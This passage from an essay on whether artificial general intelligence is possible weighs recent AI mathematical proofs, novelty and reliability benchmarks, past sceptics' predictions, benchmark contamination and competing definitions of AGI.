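How a system works can also affect how it performs in situations that nobody has tested. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer very well, but if a friend asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentioned, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain could remember the event, or say that it didn't. The language model's mistake is a failure of performance. Testers could find it by asking questions that the diary didn't answer, without knowing how the model works.

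## What the performance of AI systems shows

Without any appeal to brains, a working AGI would prove that AGI is possible. It would also establish more than argument B, which uses the brain to show that some arrangement of matter can be generally intelligent. An AGI running in a data centre would show that a digital computer can be generally intelligent and that people can build such a system.

A system that falls short of AGI can still settle part of the question. If a program translates Turkish into Welsh as well as a professional does, nothing makes that task impossible for computers. Any remaining obstacle to AGI must lie either in an ability that machines haven't shown or in combining the abilities in one system. Combining them isn't much of a problem when the tasks are separate, because a short program could pass each request to whichever system handles it best. It is harder in a job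 like running a restaurant kitchen, where the chef has to watch the pans, plan the next hour and calm down a waiter in the same minute.

### Proofs of famous conjectures

Until November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859, and it concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and a standard formula overestimates that number by 38,263. This error is small compared with the square root of a trillion, which is one million. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error in counting the primes below any number never grows much faster than that number's square root.

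On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. It was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof. According to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted it.

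Few people expected this so soon. As late as 12 August, the journalist Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude had made progress on a related problem but couldn't prove the hypothesis. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

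Alpöge did part of the work. In his announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that he chose to combine two ideas that had worked on a simpler problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what a very good mathematician and an AI can do together than of what the AI could have done alone.

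OpenAI's results are more informative about AI working alone, because the company attributes its latest papers to an internal model. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases always have smooth solutions. A month later, it released 706 significant results at once.

In papers dated 4 December, the OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with a continuous match to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere also has a smooth one. A continuous match keeps nearby points close together in both directions. A smooth match also rules out sudden changes of direction and infinitely steep slopes. For example, the function *y* = *x*<sup>3</sup> matches the number line to itself continuously but not smoothly, because its inverse, the cube root, is infinitely steep at zero. The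 number line also has a smooth match with itself (*y* = *x*), but the model constructed a space that has a continuous match to the four-dimensional sphere and no smooth one.

One such space is enough to disprove the conjecture, and Lean accepted the proof that it exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the papers also claim that infinitely many such spaces exist, which the Lean proof doesn't cover.

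These proofs drew on human ideas. One of the model's two arguments in the Poincaré case, though not the one Lean accepted, uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich (Morrison 2026, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*). According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Tristan Buckmaster posted about the progress he and Alpöge had made on the Navier–Stokes problem hours before OpenAI announced its solution. Their work built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. But mathematicians also build on one another's ideas, and they still get credit for the steps they add.

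A better reason for caution is that a computer can check a proof. A system that gets reliable feedback on every attempt can keep trying and learn from what works. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Much of life can't be definitely tested, and Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

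Mathematics itself has an example of this. Alpöge did not release a human-readable version of the Riemann proof. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, his attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Explaining a proof is also an intellectual task, and no program can check whether a reader has understood.

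### New games and easy questions

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games, to measure how well a system copes with something new. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. When the foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 79%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

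GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored lower in the standard setup, so the surrounding software caused at least part of the difference.

The improvement over the following eight months showed that the scores under 1% in March were poor evidence that this kind of AI can't deal with novelty. That is a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from the failures that remain. However, the games involve an easier kind of novelty than most people face. A game has a definite aim and responds at once to every move, whereas a new manager may wait a year to find out whether a decision was good.

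*Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues published in November 2026, looks for failures on questions that are easy for people. The researchers built its 544 questions from ones that some AI model had got wrong. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of the same question, the five averaged 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary tests show a model's best performance but not its worst.

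*EarthRecord* (2026) found something similar with questions about how land has changed in four decades of satellite images. It put 226 questions to each model three times. Each of the six leading models answered 11 to 28 questions (5% to 12%) correctly on some tries and incorrectly on others. They got another 15 to 40 wrong every time.

If a model answers a question correctly one time in three, and not by luck, a computer can evidently do the task, though not yet reliably. A question that a model always gets wrong might be beyond it. A model's best performance therefore matters more than its reliability to the claim that AGI is possible. But an actual AGI would also have to be reliable, because small errors add up. If a system has a 97% chance of getting each step right, and its errors are independent, it has only a 54% chance of completing twenty steps without a mistake. People also make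 mistakes, but they finish long jobs by noticing and correcting them.

### Predictions and outcomes

Several people who argued that AGI is impossible or out of reach also said, or seemed to say, what machines would fail to do.

| Author | What the author wrote | What the author did not claim | The record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubert Dreyfus, with Stuart Dreyfus (1988), on tacit skill | To learn as people do, a neural network must "share our needs, desires, and emotions" and have a human-like body | That no machine could ever be skilled | Networks without bodies converse, write programs and learn new games |
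| Roger Penrose (1994), on mathematical insight | Mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm" | That computers can't prove hard theorems | AI proves theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades |
| Landgrebe and Smith (2026), on dialogue | Dialogue creates contexts and shifting intentions "that AI models cannot emulate" | That models can't produce mostly correct sentences | AI passes for human in short conversations, but long ones are harder to judge |
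| Landgrebe and Smith (2026), on novel situations | Machines will fail when they meet "token sequences that are absent from their training material" | That failures on today's tests prove AGI impossible | New proofs, and up to 79% on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup |
| van Rooij and colleagues (2024), on scaling | "the performance cannot scale up" | That AGI is impossible in principle | Performance has risen steeply, but its likeness to human behaviour is disputed |

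Critics have often said that chess proved Dreyfus's predictions wrong. He wrote in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and two years later he lost to a program called Mac Hack. But he had been describing the programs of the day and mocking their makers' forecasts. His main point was that an expert's skill is mostly know-how that nobody can write down as rules. The history of AI supports this fairly well, since the programs that converse fluently learned to do so from examples, after hand-written rules had failed.

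The claim about needs and bodies has held up less well. Dreyfus could have replied that language models get their sense of what matters from text written by people with bodies. That is probably true, and it explains how a machine can do without a body of its own, but it doesn't show that a machine that learns this way must fail at some intellectual task.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis refutes a looser idea that people often take from Penrose, that a computer can calculate but can't find the kind of proof that takes insight. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize the hypothesis partly because proving it would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The proof doesn't refute Penrose's own argument, which was about whether mathematicians could know that the rules they follow are sound, so he never named an ordinary theorem that a computer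 couldn't prove.

The best-known evidence on dialogue comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), in which Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once and decide which was which. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly object that five minutes is too short for anyone's intentions to shift much.

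Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about novel situations is hard to test because "absent" from the training material could mean two things. It could mean that the exact case doesn't appear there, but almost any twenty-word sentence is absent in that sense, and chatbots handle such sentences routinely. If it means unlike anything in the training material, Landgrebe and Smith need to specify how unlike. Otherwise they can always say, after a machine has succeeded, that the case wasn't new enough. A proof that nobody had been able to find since 1859 seems new enough by any ordinary standard.

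van Rooij and colleagues have a similar problem. They say that however much AI improves "it will be off by light-years" as an imitation of people, and that impressive results are just what their theorem would lead us to expect. Anyone who thinks an AI is very human-like, they add, is "not testing it critically enough". On those terms no success could count against them. They are right that today's systems don't behave exactly as people do, since no person would write a proof of 17 million lines. But an AGI has to match what people can accomplish, and it may do so in very unhuman ways.

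Optimists have a poor record too. van Rooij and colleagues quote Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who said in 1957 that "in a visible future" machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Sixty-nine years later, they still don't. Simon was wrong about the date, but that has no bearing on whether such machines are possible.

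### Contaminated benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith reply that scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, greatly overstate what AI can do. If the questions and answers are on the internet, they may end up in a model's training material, a problem researchers call contamination. The model can then repeat answers instead of working them out. In one study that Landgrebe and Smith cite, the experimenters hid one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, and some commercial models could fill it in, which would be hard to do without having been trained on the question.

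Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in public software. The best systems scored nearly 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

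Memorised answers inflate a model's score, while tests that reject correct answers lower it. The 59.4% applies only to the problems that OpenAI chose to examine, not to the whole benchmark. Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that includes non-public software, when it was released, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer test was also deliberately harder, so contamination explains only some of the gap.

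Landgrebe and Smith connect all this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Companies want high scores, so they train for the tests. The complaint applies to many figures in AI companies' announcements, and to public leaderboards, where some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best.

The contamination objection doesn't apply to new proofs. Nobody had a finished proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to memorise, and a confident style doesn't help a proof pass Lean's checks. The nearest thing to contamination would be the use of other people's unpublished work. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown colleagues a draft of a Riemann proof some months earlier, but Mowshowitz describes it as a distinct approach and far from ready. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough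 amid swirl of controversy* that rumours about the origins of the Navier–Stokes proof circulated among mathematicians before OpenAI announced it, and that the company denied all the allegations. Even if one result drew on a rival's draft, that would hardly explain the others.

ARC-AGI-3 tests models on games they have never seen, so they can't look up the answers, but once the test was public, companies could train their models on similar games. Part of the rise in scores since March may therefore come from practice at this kind of game, which would make the scores a less reliable guide to how well the same models would handle a new job or an unfamiliar city.

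Landgrebe and Smith write that the flaws in SWE-bench Verified do "not show that capability is absent", only that this test can't establish it, and that it would be a mistake to treat bad benchmarks as support for their own thesis. They also accept that models keep improving on tests that resist contamination, though more modestly, and that language models are very effective in software engineering if people review the output carefully. They still need an ability that people have and no machine will ever acquire, which the benchmark audits can't provide.

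### Has AGI already arrived?

Some researchers think AGI already exists, which would settle whether it is possible. In the 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig predicted that people would come to recognise that year's chatbots, with all their faults, as "the first true examples of artificial general intelligence". They compared the chatbots to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and unreliable but could in principle run any program. They judged the chatbots by their generality. Earlier AI did the one thing its makers had trained it for, while the new models could discuss almost any topic, in many languages, and take on tasks that nobody had prepared them for.

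Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues made a similar case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear* (*Nature*, February 2026). They argued that critics hold machines to a standard that no person meets. Nobody is good at everything (Einstein couldn't speak Mandarin), so in their view a machine doesn't have to be perfect or universal to be generally intelligent.

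A median adult is a fairer standard than perfection, and it exposes different weaknesses. *A Definition of AGI* divided human abilities into ten areas, and in October 2025 it gave GPT-5 a score of 57%, on a scale where a well-educated adult would score 100%. The model did well at mathematics, reading and writing, but scored zero for storing long-term memories. The chatbots of 2025 kept nothing from a conversation after it ended unless another program saved notes for them, whereas an office worker can remember a colleague's explanation a month later. Newer models would no doubt score higher overall, but a model that couldn't form new memories would still have trouble doing most jobs, even if it were excellent at mathematics.

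Whether AGI exists therefore depends heavily on the definition. If breadth is enough, it has existed since about 2023. If a system has to match the median person on most cognitive tasks, as Genewein and colleagues propose, the best systems of December 2026 may well qualify, but confirming this would take a careful comparison with ordinary adults. Burnell and colleagues' test is more demanding, because a system has to beat the median in all ten faculties and could easily fail in perception. Under OpenAI's charter, a system has to outperform people at most economically valuable work. That includes nursing, plumbing and cooking, so a system without a body would have to outperform people at nearly everything else.

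No AI system has yet been shown to do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do, which is the standard for AGI. Models still misread simple pictures and change their answers from one try to the next. These failures are unlikely to reflect an obstacle in principle. Models usually understand simple pictures, which would be hard to explain if a law of nature or a theorem prevented computers from doing so. If there is a real limit, it is more likely to be in learning a job over several years, with little feedback and no one to check the results. Tests that last an afternoon can't measure that ability.
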